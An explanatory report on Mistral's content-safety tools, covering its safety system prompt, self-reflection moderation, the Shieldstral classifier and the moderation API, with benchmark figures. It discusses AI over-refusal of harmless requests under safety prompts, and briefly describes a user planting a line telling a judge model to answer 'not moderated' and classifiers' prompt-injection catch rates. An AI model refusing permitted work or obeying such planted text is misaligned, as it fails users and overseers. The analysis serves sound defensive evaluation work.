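Ten unsafe answers to 100 simple requests are hard to reconcile with none in 175. The difference may come from the questions, the labelling, or the way Vidgen and colleagues inserted the prompt, as plain text after a label. They still recommended a safety prompt as a first line of defence for open models. They didn't test over-refusal. Three of them, including Röttger, had also worked on XSTest, so the two results aren't wholly independent.

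In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) wrote 100 harmful and 100 harmless "how to" questions and sampled 20 replies to each from the models they tested. They reported the share of harmful questions that got at least one compliant reply and the share of harmless questions that got at least one refusal. Their version of Mistral's prompt was slightly reworded and began by telling the model it was an AI assistant.

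Their figures supply the half of the trade-off that Jiang and colleagues left out. For the first version of Mistral 7B's instruct model, the two sets of results fit together like this:

| System prompt | MT-Bench score (Jiang and colleagues) | Harmful questions answered at least once (Zheng and colleagues) | Harmless questions refused at least once (Zheng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.84 | 65% | 0% |
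| Mistral's | 6.58 | 31% | 0% |
| Llama 2's | 6.38 | 20% | 5% |

The order fits Mistral's claim. Llama 2's prompt restricted the model more and reduced its usefulness more, and Mistral's prompt fell between Llama 2's and no prompt. A developer who chose Mistral's prompt over Llama 2's accepted more harmful answers in exchange for better ordinary ones.

Only 109 of the 2,000 replies to harmful questions complied, or about 5%, but 31% of the questions produced at least one harmful answer in 20 tries. If every reply had carried the same independent risk, about two thirds of the questions would have done so. The failures were therefore concentrated in certain questions, and someone who asked one of those could often succeed by asking again.

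The model refused direct commands less reliably. On AdvBench, a public set of harmful instructions, the safety prompt reduced the share it complied with only from 86% to 72%. The same prompt reduced compliance from 51% to 5% in the next version of the instruct model. The prompt's effect therefore depended mostly on the model it was used with.

The prompt's effect on usefulness was less consistent. Zheng and colleagues also used AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which another model compares answers to harmless instructions. With Mistral's prompt, the first version's score rose from 56% to 65%, while the second version's fell from 79% to 74%. They used only 100 instructions, so differences of this size could be partly due to chance. Even so, the 3.8% drop on MT-Bench doesn't show that every model would lose the same amount.

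### Whether a safety prompt helps a model recognise harm

A safety prompt might reduce harmful answers by helping the model recognize harmful requests, or just by making it more likely to refuse. Zheng and colleagues examined the internals of eight models to find out which explanation was right.

A model turns the text of a request into long lists of numbers called hidden states. Zheng and colleagues took the final hidden state before the model began its reply, for every question with and without each safety prompt. They then reduced each list to two numbers to plot it as a point on a chart.

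Harmful and harmless questions already formed largely separate groups without a safety prompt. The models could tell them apart but often answered the harmful ones anyway. Adding a safety prompt moved both groups in similar directions, generally towards the region where refusals were more common, without noticeably widening the gap between them. The shift in harmless questions explains why a safety prompt can cause over-refusal.

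For the two Mistral models, the charts captured only 26% and 29% of the variation in the hidden states, so they might have missed some improvement. Zheng and colleagues checked several more dimensions and found none.

They then replaced the words of the prompt with numbers and, without changing the model, trained these numbers to push harmful questions towards refusal and harmless ones away from it. When they started from Mistral's wording, the training cut the first instruct model's compliance on AdvBench from 72% to 7%. The real words nearest to the trained numbers formed almost the same prompt they had started with, so the improvement couldn't be written out as better English. The method requires access to the weights, so a customer who can only set a flag in an API can't use it.

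In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) asked a similar question about current models, studying only the models' replies. They tested eight kinds of system prompt on 13 models from eight families, none of them Mistral's. They took two measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to distinguish how well people detect something from how readily they report it.

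Let *H* be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and *F* the share of safe ones it refuses. The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

A higher *d′* means the model's refusals better separate unsafe from safe requests. A lower *c* means the model refuses more readily, whatever the request.

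The system prompts mainly changed *c*. Gupta and Tanwisuth also compared three kinds of prompt: vague ones that told the model to prioritise safety, explicit ones that set out when to decline, and a third kind that added a default for uncertain cases. The average *c* fell from 0.51 to 0.44 and then to 0.36, while *d′* stayed at about 2.4. Mistral's prompt is vague in this sense. If the pattern holds for Mistral's models, a more precise version would have made them refuse more without making them better at choosing what to refuse.

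Their evidence is weak in places. They tested the three most advanced models on 30 requests or fewer, and a small language model labelled the replies. A human rater agreed with the final labels on only 69% of a sample of 105.

The older results for Mistral 7B only partly fit the pattern. Applying the same formulas to XSTest's full refusals shows a large shift towards refusing, with *c* falling from about 1.6 without the safety prompt to 0.1 with it. But *d′* also rises, from about 1.7 to 2.5. The first instruct model had learned little about refusing, so the prompt may have supplied information that better-trained models have already learned. The rise is uncertain because the starting value depends on only two refused questions out of 250.

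Other recent models also refuse more harmless requests when given a safety prompt. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found that a safety-oriented system prompt made all three tested models safer against attacks in which a model has to piece together a harmful aim from a long text. But on 100 sensitive but harmless requests, the prompt raised complete refusals from 4.7% to 11.7% for GPT-oss-20b and from 2.3% to 13.3% for GPT-5.2, both OpenAI models. That prompt differed from Mistral's, so the figures show only that the trade-off persists in stronger models.

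### From an instruction to a filter

In November 2025, Mistral's documentation page on the flag, *Moderation*, still offered it without any warning. By 18 March 2026, Mistral had marked the flag as deprecated, meaning that developers should stop relying on it even if it still works. The changelog has no entry for the decision, but the deprecation notice recommends custom guardrails, which Mistral launched on 12 March, so Mistral probably added the notice between then and 18 March.

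Mistral's stated reason is that custom guardrails give developers more control over categories and thresholds. The old flag gave every developer the same four sentences, even one who wanted to block sexual content but allow medical advice. A guardrail can block the first and allow the second. It also returns scores and a distinct error when it blocks a request, so the developer can count the blocks and investigate mistakes.

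A guardrail adds no text to the conversation, so a request that passes gets the same answer as it would without one. This avoids the drop in MT-Bench score that Jiang and colleagues measured with the safety prompt. The classifier can still refuse harmless requests, but the developer can raise a threshold to reduce this.

With a guardrail instead of the safety prompt, developers lose influence over how the model writes its reply. The prompt was in the model's context as it wrote, so the model could soften an answer, leave out a dangerous detail or refuse part of a request. A guardrail can only let a message through or block it. It can't make a reply more truthful, fair or positive, as Mistral had requested in the prompt.

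The loss matters most when a dangerous question could get a helpful answer. Vidgen and colleagues warned that blocking based on prompts alone could shut down safe conversations, since many alarming requests can receive either a safe or an unsafe reply. A person who asks about the easiest way to commit suicide might get sympathy and a helpline number from a well-instructed model. If a guardrail is set to block self-harm, that person instead gets the developer's error message, if any.

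Developers can still use both methods by copying the four sentences into their own system prompt and adding a guardrail. The sentences also work in a self-hosted model, where the flag was never available.

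## Asking a language model to judge the text: self-reflection and Shieldstral

The safety prompt is meant to change what a model writes. In the same paper, Jiang and colleagues proposed self-reflection, in which Mistral 7B judges text that is already written. In August 2026 Mistral released Shieldstral, a small open model trained only to make such judgements.

### How self-reflection works

The developer writes a prompt containing a list of categories and the text to be judged, and asks the model for one label. Ordinary software then handles the text according to the label.

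Besides "acceptable", Jiang and colleagues used three groups:

- crime, including fraud, terrorism and child abuse
- hate, harassment and violence, a group that also covers bullying, discrimination and self-harm
- advice that calls for a qualified professional, such as a doctor, lawyer or financial adviser

Many services would want to allow some of the third group. Because the model labels the text with its group, the developer can decide afterwards which groups to block. A medical information service, for example, could ignore the advice label and act on the other two. Jiang and colleagues also suggested using the method on forum comments and to monitor what people write about a brand, where there may be no chatbot.

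Jiang and colleagues didn't publish their prompt, but Mistral later included an example in its documentation, with categories that differ from the paper's: physical harm, economic harm and fraud. Physical harm includes weapons development, the operation of power and water infrastructure, and content that encourages self-harm. Economic harm includes gambling, payday lending and automated decisions about who gets credit or a job. Fraud includes scams, plagiarism and spam. The model must answer with only the category name, or with "not moderated" if none applies.

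Mistral told developers to adapt the example prompt, and most would need to. Racist abuse fits none of the three categories, so a model that followed the prompt exactly would let it through. An engineer's question about running a water plant might count as physical harm. The prompt also allows only one label, even when categories overlap. A fake cancer cure is both a fraud and a danger to health, so a developer who blocks only physical harm will miss it whenever the model labels it "fraud".

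### What 99.4% precision means here

Jiang and colleagues tested self-reflection on equal numbers of ordinary and adversarial prompts and reported 99.4% precision at 95.6% recall. Acceptable prompts were the positives, so precision here is the share of accepted prompts that really were acceptable.

With 1,000 prompts of each kind, those rates give roughly these counts:

| | Accepted | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
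| 1,000 acceptable prompts | 956 | 44 |
| 1,000 harmful prompts | 6 | 994 |

On this test, Mistral 7B wrongly flagged about 44 acceptable prompts and missed about 6 harmful ones, so most of its errors came from being too strict. With harmful prompts as the positives, its recall was 99.4% and its precision was 95.8% (994 of 1,038 flagged prompts).

Most services receive far more harmless messages than harmful ones, and this makes the 44 matter much more than the 6. If *h* is the share of prompts that are harmful, the share of flags that are correct is

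$$\frac{0.994\,h}{0.994\,h + 0.044\,(1-h)}$$

If 1 in 100 prompts is harmful, then out of 10,000 prompts the model flags about 99 harmful ones and 436 harmless ones, so only 19% of its flags are correct. If 1 in 1,000 is harmful, that share drops to 2%. Mistral's own precision figure would rise above 99.9% in the first case, because nearly all the prompts the model accepts were harmless to begin with.

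Whether this is tolerable depends on what happens after a flag. If a person reviews each flagged prompt, more than four in five reviews are wasted, but reviewers read only about 5% of the traffic. If the software blocks flagged prompts automatically, it blocks about one in 23 harmless requests.

All of this assumes that the original rates would hold on a live service, but there is little evidence either way. Jiang and colleagues didn't publish the test set or its size, and Quetzalcoatl-homotopy also asked for a sample of it in the same unanswered Hugging Face discussion. The test used only prompts, although Mistral recommends the method for replies too. The "standard" prompts may also have been easy to tell from adversarial ones. A set full of questions like the one about killing a Linux process would probably have produced more false flags.

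### A second call to the same model

Self-reflection needs only the ordinary API, so a developer can add it in an afternoon. But each check is another call to a full language model, which processes the whole text again to produce a word or two. Mistral suggested Mistral Large 2 as the judge, which makes each check expensive. Checking both the message and the reply turns one call into three. Checking the reply also delays it, unless the application displays it first and removes it if it fails the check.

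The judge may also miss the same problems as the model that wrote the text. If a model doesn't recognise a slang name for a drug, it may explain how to make the drug and then label its own explanation acceptable. A user can also try to influence the judge by adding a line that tells it to answer "not moderated", because the text being judged is in the same prompt as the instructions.

Zheng and colleagues found that the models they studied could recognise harm internally without acting on it. That would help explain how Mistral 7B could answer most of Röttger's unsafe questions without a safety prompt and still do so well as a judge. Asking explicitly whether a text is harmful may bring out a distinction that the model does not act on when answering a request.

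Not every model can judge text this way without training. When Mistral gave moderation questions to Ministral 3B, the base model for Shieldstral, the model flagged nothing until it had safety training.

### Shieldstral's three fields and one score

Mistral AI released Shieldstral's weights under Apache 2.0. The company describes it as a 3-billion-parameter model, but its page in Mistral's model catalogue, *Shieldstral 1.0* (2026), lists 3.8 billion. According to Ponak's *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community*, Mistral built the model to screen its own fine-tuning data and to check inputs and outputs in Vibe. ROOST is an organisation that develops open-source safety tools. Outside customers have to host Shieldstral themselves, because Mistral doesn't offer it through its API.

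Mistral's moderation API scores text against a fixed list of categories. With Shieldstral, the developer writes the rule as a question in plain language, and can change the rule by editing the sentence. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, the technical report, describe a request with three fields:

- **Instruct** sets the context and how strict to be, for example by telling the model that it is a strict moderator with a low tolerance.
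- **Query** is one yes-or-no question, such as whether the content promotes physical violence.
- **Document** is the content under review: a message, a reply, both together, or an image with or without text.

A fixed system message tells the model to answer only "yes" or "no". The software doesn't wait for a sentence. It takes the raw scores, called logits, that the model gives to those two words as its next word, and converts them into a number between 0 and 1:

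$$s = \frac{\exp(z_{\text{yes}})}{\exp(z_{\text{yes}}) + \exp(z_{\text{no}})}$$

Suppose the logit for "yes" is 3 and the logit for "no" is 1. Then exp(3) is about 20.1 and exp(1) is about 2.7, so the score is 20.1 / 22.8, or 0.88. The score depends only on the gap between the logits. Equal logits give 0.5, the default threshold, and a gap of 4 in favour of "yes" gives 0.98.

Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*, a set of worked examples, shows the scores the model gave to several short texts. Under a question about promoting physical violence, a request for exercises to build core strength scored 0.003, and a request for a way to hurt someone without being caught scored 0.986. Mistral then put three different questions about one text, in which the writer calls somebody an idiot and promises that they will get what is coming to them:

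| Question | Score | Flagged at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech against a protected group? | 0.007 | No |
| Harassment or personal attacks? | 0.998 | Yes |
| Threats of violence or harm? | 0.798 | Yes |

The low hate speech score is useful because the text is plainly nasty, and a cruder classifier might have flagged it in every category. The threat is vaguer than the insult and scores lower.

In another example, a user of a children's learning site asks for a scary story about monsters that eat people. The request scored 0.531, so it fails at thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5 but passes at 0.7. A small change in the threshold can reverse decisions like this one, while the exercise question would pass at any sensible setting.

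Developers can also ask Shieldstral about the quality of a reply. Mistral gave it a conversation in which a user says they no longer see the point in anything and the assistant responds with sympathy and a crisis line. Mistral asked whether the assistant had failed to offer crisis resources or had given harmful advice, and Shieldstral returned a score of 0.018.

A service with ten rules can make a separate call for each rule to find out which one a text broke. It can also list all ten subjects in the Instruct field and ask once whether the content is unsafe. This takes one call instead of ten, but the score doesn't show which rule the text broke.

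### Training a model to tell similar rules apart

Calvi and colleagues trained Shieldstral on about 54.1 million examples: 45.2 million texts from public datasets, 4.4 million texts that a language model wrote for the purpose, and 4.5 million examples with images. The public datasets used different definitions of harm and different labels. Some had only "safe" and "unsafe", while others had dozens of categories. The team turned every label into a yes-or-no question about the text so that they could train one model on all the datasets.

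They also assigned each dataset a level of strictness and wrote it into the instructions. Jailbreak attempts and images got strict instructions, general safety and hate speech got moderate ones, and data on the quality of replies got lenient ones. A model trained this way should learn to flag borderline content under strict instructions and let it pass under lenient ones.

Since each level went with a type of data, Shieldstral might learn to treat "strict" as a hint that the text is a jailbreak attempt, without learning where a stricter moderator would draw the line on the same text. A direct test would use identical texts with different correct answers at each level. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, built such a test before Shieldstral came out, using 4,000 items that human annotators had graded by severity. Classifiers did much worse at some levels than at others. Qwen3Guard,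 a classifier from Alibaba, lost 19.2% of its score on user prompts between the strict and the loose standard, even though the testers had chosen a separate threshold for each. Ding and colleagues also presented their own classifier, which did better.

Another weakness of the public data was that a model could do well on most of it by learning to spot anything unpleasant, whatever the question. To prevent this, Calvi and colleagues paired harmful texts with questions about harms the texts didn't contain. For instance, a text that attacked one ethnic group also appeared with a question about a different group, and the correct answer was "no".

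A language model wrote the 4.4 million synthetic texts. It was given a safe text and two neighbouring categories, and was told to rewrite the text so that it violated one category but not the other. It also wrote a question about each category. One of the resulting texts encourages somebody to wait until the people in a building are asleep and then set fire to it. Shieldstral had to answer "yes" to the question about encouraging physical violence and "no" to the question about the neighbouring category. Because the text was the same for both questions, Shieldstral couldn't answer both correctly by judging only whether the text was dangerous.

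Calvi and colleagues measured how much this contributed, using a validation set of categories that they had designed separately from the training ones:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B without safety training | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on public data | 90.8% | 46.0% | 61.1% |
| Trained on public and synthetic data | 75.9% | 95.0% | 84.4% |
| Final merged model | 92.0% | 85.7% | 88.7% |

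F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

It is pulled towards the lower of the two. A classifier with 90% precision and 50% recall has an F1 of 64%.

The model trained on public data missed more than half the violations. Adding the synthetic texts fixed that, but the model then flagged too much. For the final version, Calvi and colleagues blended the weights of three models, with 60% from the one trained on all the data, 30% from the one trained on public data, and 10% from Ministral's ordinary instruct model. The blend missed more violations than the model trained on all the data but raised far fewer false alarms.

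F1 can overstate how good a classifier is when most of the test items are violations. The untrained Ministral flagged nothing and was right 37.8% of the time, so about 62% of the items were violations. A program that flagged everything would have had a precision of 62% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of about 77%. The model trained on public data alone did worse than that. The improvement from 77% to 88.7% is a better measure of the final model than the improvement from zero.

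### Mistral's results against other classifiers

Calvi and colleagues compared Shieldstral with ten other classifiers. Its main competitor was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, one of two open models that OpenAI introduced in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). Developers give the model a written policy, and it reasons about the policy before answering.

| Test | Shieldstral (3B), F1 | Best rival, F1 |
|---|---|---|
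| Text, average | 84.9% | GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, 84.9% |
| Images and image-text, average | 83.8% | OmniGuard-7B, 77.6% |
| New rules | 91.3% | GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, 94.1% |

On text, Shieldstral tied with a model nearly seven times larger. Qwen3Guard-8B and Nvidia's Nemotron-3.5-Safety-4B were close behind, averaging 84.0% and 83.3%, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models*. Meta's LlamaGuard-4-12B scored much lower, at 69.1%. Qwen3Guard can mark content as controversial, and its 84.0% averages two versions of its results, one treating such content as safe and the other as unsafe. A deployer would use whichever version suited the service, so a gap of less than one point shouldn't decide the choice between Shieldstral and Qwen3Guard.

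Shieldstral's lead on images is larger, but it is based on only three benchmarks. Shieldstral scored highest on two of them. On the third, it scored 72.0% against 81.4% for LlavaGuard, the classifier that benchmark is named after.

Shieldstral can also detect refusals. On replies from XSTest, the set of questions by Röttger and colleagues, its F1 was 94.6%, compared with 94.9% for OpenAI's model. A developer could use this to count how often a product refuses requests. In the tests of Mistral's safety prompt, a program that searched for phrases like "I'm sorry" had missed many refusals.

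For the test on new rules, Calvi and colleagues designed 52 narrow categories, grouped them into 26 broader ones and then 12 broader still, and wrote one fixed question for each. A language model then rewrote a harmless text into two harmful ones, only one of which matched the question. In one example, the original text was a question about whether people could control gravity with their minds. One rewrite described physical harm and the other a kidnapping. When asked about deliberate physical harm, Shieldstral had to answer "yes" for the first and "no" for the second.

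Shieldstral wasn't trained on these exact categories, and the team used different language models to write the test and the training texts. But ten of the 12 broadest groups have a counterpart in the training data, and the test covers familiar harms such as weapons, fraud, hate speech and drug dealing. The 91.3% score is therefore weak evidence of how well Shieldstral would enforce a very different rule, such as a bank's ban on its assistant discussing competitors' mortgages.

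Performance can drop quickly on a harder task. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* gives the 20-billion-parameter model a score of 43.6% on a test that counted an item as correct only if the model judged it correctly under several policies at once. The tasks are too different to compare this score directly with 94.1%, but a service that enforces many rules is closer to the multi-policy test.

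Shieldstral scores lower than OpenAI's model on new rules, but it is faster. It produces one word, while OpenAI's model writes out a long chain of reasoning before each verdict, so Shieldstral is much cheaper to run on every message. It also gives no reasons, so a moderator handling an appeal would have only a score, such as 0.93. Ponak reports that a handful of organisations run both kinds of classifier at different stages.

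### Weak languages, disguised text and outside tests

According to Mistral's Hugging Face model card for Shieldstral 1.0 3B, the model's reliability varies between languages and subjects, some of its training labels are wrong, and disguised text or very long documents can reduce its accuracy. Mistral trained the model on sequences of up to 32,000 tokens (pieces of words) and advises developers to stay within that length.

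On user prompts, Shieldstral's F1 was 91.4% in English, 85.6% in French, 77.9% in Arabic and 55.5% in Indonesian. Mistral's list of 12 languages for the model includes Arabic but not Indonesian. OpenAI's model scored 78.5% on the same Indonesian prompts, so the language alone doesn't explain Shieldstral's low score. On replies, Shieldstral did well in both Arabic and Indonesian.

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, September 2026) reports an outside comparison of 35 open classifiers on 19 groups of benchmarks. Shieldstral came fourth overall, with a median time of 14.7 milliseconds per request, against 53 and 72 for the top two. The researchers' own model came third, and they wrote three of the 19 groups of tests, so its place just above Shieldstral means little. Their results for Shieldstral are more informative, since they had no reason to favour it.

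Results from Oblakov and colleagues support Mistral's ranking better than its absolute scores. On ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a chatbot, Shieldstral had the highest F1 in both teams' tests, but Mistral reported 84.1% while Oblakov and colleagues measured 61%. They also measured lower scores than Mistral for Qwen3Guard-8B (58% against 75.6%) and LlamaGuard-4 (26% against 51%), so the two teams probably prepared or scored the data differently.

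Oblakov and colleagues also tested Russian requests disguised by tricks such as transliteration, swapped characters and the wrong keyboard layout. Shieldstral missed 13% of harmful requests in plain Russian and 24% of disguised ones, and its false alarm rate rose from 4% to 8%. Its F1 rose from 0.72 to 0.82 even though both error rates worsened, because a much larger share of the disguised requests was harmful.

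Shieldstral caught 74% of 4,417 English prompt injections, which are texts that try to override a model's instructions. The best classifier in the comparison caught 90%. These tests used a general question about whether a text was safe or unsafe. A question specifically about attempts to override instructions might catch more, but Oblakov and colleagues didn't measure how well any classifier applies a custom rule.

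### When the rule is badly worded

The maker of a fixed classifier can measure its mistakes before release. With Shieldstral, the deployer writes the question that forms part of the classifier, and a poor question can ruin the result without producing an error message.

The simplest mistake is to ask Shieldstral whether content is safe instead of whether it is unsafe. The model can answer such questions correctly, because about 30% of the question wordings in its image training were inverse ones, such as whether an image is safe from violence. But Mistral's sample code treats any score above the threshold as unsafe, so a developer who uses it with the question "Is this suitable for children?" will block the suitable content and allow the unsuitable content.

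A question can also be unclear. The one that gave the monster story its score of 0.531 reads, in part, "could the result of the prompt language or themes inappropriate for children under 10". The question is missing a verb and is about what a story might contain, which depends on how the assistant writes it. The middling score may reflect either a borderline request or a confusing question.

Broad questions seem to be harder than narrow ones. In the results by Calvi and colleagues, Shieldstral's F1 was 92.2% for espionage and 95.3% for terrorism, but only 74.4% for "State Security", the category that combines them. It scored 90.8% for genocide and 91.9% for violent threats, but 72.6% for "Mass Violence", which covers both. "Mass Violence" is a poor name for that category, since a threat against one person isn't mass violence. A deployer who writes a rule under a vague heading may get the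 same drop and won't notice it without a labelled test set.

Ponak reports that in ROOST's testing, Shieldstral did better with detailed, explicit policies than with terse ones. ROOST published no figures to support this, but the criticism is more credible because ROOST made it while welcoming the model into its collection. Mistral's examples are mostly terse. A developer who copies "Does this content promote physical violence?" leaves it up to the model whether boxing commentary, war reporting or a crime novel counts.

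When a policy leaves such gaps, the model fills them with what it learned in training. Ponak points out that this can go unnoticed, because a model will score well as long as its own judgement happens to match the deployer's rules. *LPG* (2026) shows this failure in another classifier. The study took texts that violated a written policy and deleted only the rule they had broken, so that the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard-8B, a model specialised in following custom policies, changed its verdict in 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general model half its size, did so in 64%, and in 82% when it reasoned first.

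Shieldstral's contrastive training was meant to prevent this by requiring different answers about the same text when the question changed. The model's high scores on neighbouring categories suggest that the training worked for well-known kinds of harm. The experiment with deleted rules would be a fairer test for a company's own policy, and easy to repeat because the weights are public.

Rules with exceptions are harder still. *SafePyramid* (2026), which came out two months before Shieldstral, tested ten leading language models and five configurable classifiers on policies supplied with each request. The models and classifiers were far from reliable, especially when one rule depended on another or the policy defined a new concept. Checking one rule at a time improved the results, which fits Mistral's advice to ask a single question in each call. For a rule such as "no dosage advice unless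 the user is a verified nurse", Shieldstral can judge whether the text gives dosage advice, and ordinary software can check the user's account.

Deployers can find most of these faults by testing a question on a few hundred messages from their own service, already labelled by people, and counting both kinds of error. The messages need to include plenty of harmless ones that touch on the forbidden subject. Without them, the test can miss faults like those The Decoder describes in a filter on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Users reported that the filter had flagged the analysis of MRI scans as bioterrorism, and a medical physicist called the model unusable because the word "nuclear" came up so often in his work. ROOST also collects well-written policies that others can reuse.

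## The moderation API and custom guardrails

Developers who use Shieldstral write their own rules and may word them badly. Mistral's moderation API, which is almost two years older, has a fixed list of categories. Developers choose which categories matter and how high a score counts as a violation.

Mistral launched the API in November 2024. To build the classifier, Mistral trained Ministral 8B, a small general-purpose language model it had released a month earlier, on examples in 11 languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Russian. The API cost $0.10 per million tokens, so screening a million messages of 200 tokens each cost $20 (Mistral, 2024). One call scores a text in every category, whereas self-reflection returns a single label.

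### Nine categories and two endpoints

The 2024 version had nine categories, which Mistral defined in its documentation:

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Sexual | Explicit material and solicitation, but generally not sexual health education |
| Hate and discrimination | Hostility towards people because of race, religion, disability or another protected characteristic |
| Violence and threats | Threats, glorification or descriptions of physical violence, and instructions for it |
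| Dangerous and criminal content | Promotion of crimes or extreme risks, and instructions for them |
| Self-harm | Encouragement, methods and statements of intent, including for eating disorders |
| Health | Detailed or tailored medical advice, and attempts to get it |
| Financial | Detailed or tailored financial advice, and attempts to get it |
| Law | Detailed or tailored legal advice, and attempts to get it |
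| Personal information | Requests for names, addresses, account numbers and similar details, or disclosure of them |

Developers can send text to either of two endpoints, the addresses at which the API accepts requests. One takes isolated pieces of text, such as forum comments. The other takes a conversation and scores its last message, using the earlier messages as context. For example, "How much should I take?" means little by itself, but it is a medical question after a discussion of painkillers and could signal danger after a discussion of suicide.

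The API returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category, along with a true-or-false flag based on Mistral's threshold. In one of Mistral's examples, a text scored 0.999 for violence and less than 0.0002 for everything else. The scores are independent, so a text can violate several categories at once. Mistral chose the default thresholds that worked best on its internal test set. It advises developers with a particular goal, such as fewer false positives, to ignore the flags and set their own thresholds on the scores.

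The flags don't always match the written definitions. In a tutorial on the service, Mistral submitted a message in which someone says they hate a woman and her "odious face" and proposes revenge. The classifier flagged it for violence and for hate and discrimination, and Mistral called both flags correct. But the definition of hate and discrimination requires a protected characteristic, and the message doesn't mention one. Developers who need that distinction should test the classifier on their own messages before relying on the category name.

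### Why advice is a category

Three of the nine categories cover medical, financial and legal advice, even though a question about a mortgage isn't harmful in the way that a threat is. In its launch post, Mistral AI described unqualified advice and the disclosure of personal information as harms that models themselves generate, and called including them a pragmatic approach to safety.

Businesses have reason to want these categories. If a bank's chatbot tells a customer to move a pension into shares and the customer loses money, the bank may face a complaint or a lawsuit. The bank may want its chatbot to explain what an index fund is but refer anyone who asks for a personal recommendation to an adviser. The words "detailed or tailored" in the definition are meant to separate these two kinds of request.

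Other businesses will find the same categories a nuisance. In Mistral's tutorial, the example of a safe message is a request for advice on investing in a technology start-up, and the classifier flagged it as financial. The flag was correct under the definition, but a developer who blocked every flagged message would have turned away an ordinary customer. The personal information category can cause similar trouble for a shop's chatbot, which has to ask for an address before it can arrange a delivery. The definition covers both the question and the customer's answer.

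Mistral's tutorial deals with this by checking only the first five categories in the table. The API still scores all nine, and the developer's software determines which scores to act on.

### How accurate the classifier is

On Mistral's internal test set, the 2024 version's precision ranged from 0.8 to 0.9 and its recall from 0.7 to 0.99, depending on the category. At the bottom of those ranges, the classifier missed three violations in ten, and one in five of its flags was wrong. The documentation doesn't match these figures to categories, so a company that cares only about self-harm can't tell whether the classifier misses 1% or 30% of violations in that category.

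The launch post has a chart of performance by category, measured by AUC PR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Each threshold gives one pair of precision and recall values, and the curve plots all the pairs. A perfect classifier has an area of 1, while one that assigns scores at random has an area roughly equal to the share of violations in the test set. The measure is useful for comparing classifiers because it doesn't depend on a choice of threshold, but for the same reason a developer can't use it to work out how many mistakes to expect at the threshold they use.

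Mistral's figures also make it hard to work out how many harmless messages the classifier flags, because Mistral doesn't give the share of test messages that were violations. In a category with precision and recall of 0.85, the classifier would have flagged 15% of the harmless messages if half the test messages were violations, but only 1.7% if a tenth were, a difference that a busy service would notice immediately.

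At launch, Mistral hadn't compared its classifier with OpenAI's moderation API or with Perspective, a comment-scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit, as Dataconomy's *Mistral launches customizable content moderation API* (2024) pointed out. Assoudi (2025), in *A Comparative Benchmark of a Moroccan Darija Toxicity Detection Model*, later compared it with OpenAI's on about 630 online comments in Moroccan Arabic, roughly half of them toxic:

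| Classifier | Toxic comments, F1 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Typica.ai | 0.834 | 83.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, given a moderation prompt | 0.743 | 65.9% |
| OpenAI moderation API | 0.589 | 65.2% |
| Mistral moderation API | 0.588 | 64.9% |

Mistral's classifier caught only about 47% of the toxic comments and wrongly flagged about 16% of the clean ones. For example, both Mistral's and OpenAI's classifiers missed a comment that cursed whoever had raised a man and called him neither a man nor a woman. Claude caught 94% of the toxic comments but also flagged a large share of the clean ones.

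Assoudi founded Typica.ai, the company behind the winning classifier, and built the test set partly from the company's own labels, so the size of the classifier's lead is doubtful. He had no obvious reason to favour either Mistral or OpenAI, which makes the near tie between them more credible. The result doesn't contradict Mistral's own recall figures, which cover languages it trained for. Arabic is on Mistral's list, but Moroccan Arabic differs considerably from standard Arabic. Assoudi used the default flags, and lower thresholds would probably have caught more insults but also raised more false alarms.

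### What changed in the 2026 version

Mistral released a new classifier, mistral-moderation-2603, in March 2026. According to Mistral AI, it is free and accepts up to 128,000 tokens, enough for a very long conversation.

The new version has 11 categories. Mistral split "dangerous and criminal content" into two and added a category for jailbreaking. The split makes sense because many physically dangerous activities aren't crimes, and vice versa. A climbing forum might tolerate talk of scaling cliffs without a rope but not of selling stolen equipment. The 2024 version used a single score for both.

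The new definitions are also broader in one respect. The old category covered content that "promotes or provides instructions for" illegal or extremely hazardous activities, while the new ones cover content that "describes or promotes" them. Read literally, the new wording includes newspaper crime reports and most detective novels. A developer would have to test how closely the classifier follows it.

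Unlike the other categories, jailbreaking concerns the user's method, whatever the subject. Blocking a jailbreak attempt is useful when the classifier doesn't detect the harmful request hidden inside it. But a security teacher who asks how jailbreaks work may use much the same words as an attacker.

Mistral reports precision of 0.8 to 1.0 and recall of 0.7 to 1.0 for the new version. Both upper limits have risen but the lower limits haven't changed, so the weakest category may be no better than before. Mistral used its internal test set again and hasn't said whether the set changed along with the categories.

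Its documentation is also partly out of date. A sample result for the new classifier in Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing* still lists the nine old categories. The sample text, about planning to take over the world, scores 0.97 for "dangerous and criminal content", a category that no longer exists. A developer who copies these category names may write rules that don't match the classifier's output.

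### A guardrail request, step by step

A developer who uses the moderation API by itself has to write code that calls the classifier, compares the scores with thresholds and decides what to do. Custom guardrails, which Mistral launched with the new classifier, move that work to Mistral's servers. The developer includes the rules in the request for an answer, and Mistral applies them.

In an example from its documentation, Mistral sends the question "How far is the moon from Earth?" to one of its small models with a guardrail that has these settings:

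- **custom_category_thresholds** sets the threshold to 0.1 for sexual content and 0.1 for self-harm.
- **ignore_other_categories** is false, so the classifier evaluates the other nine categories as well.
- **action** is "block", which stops the request if there is a violation.
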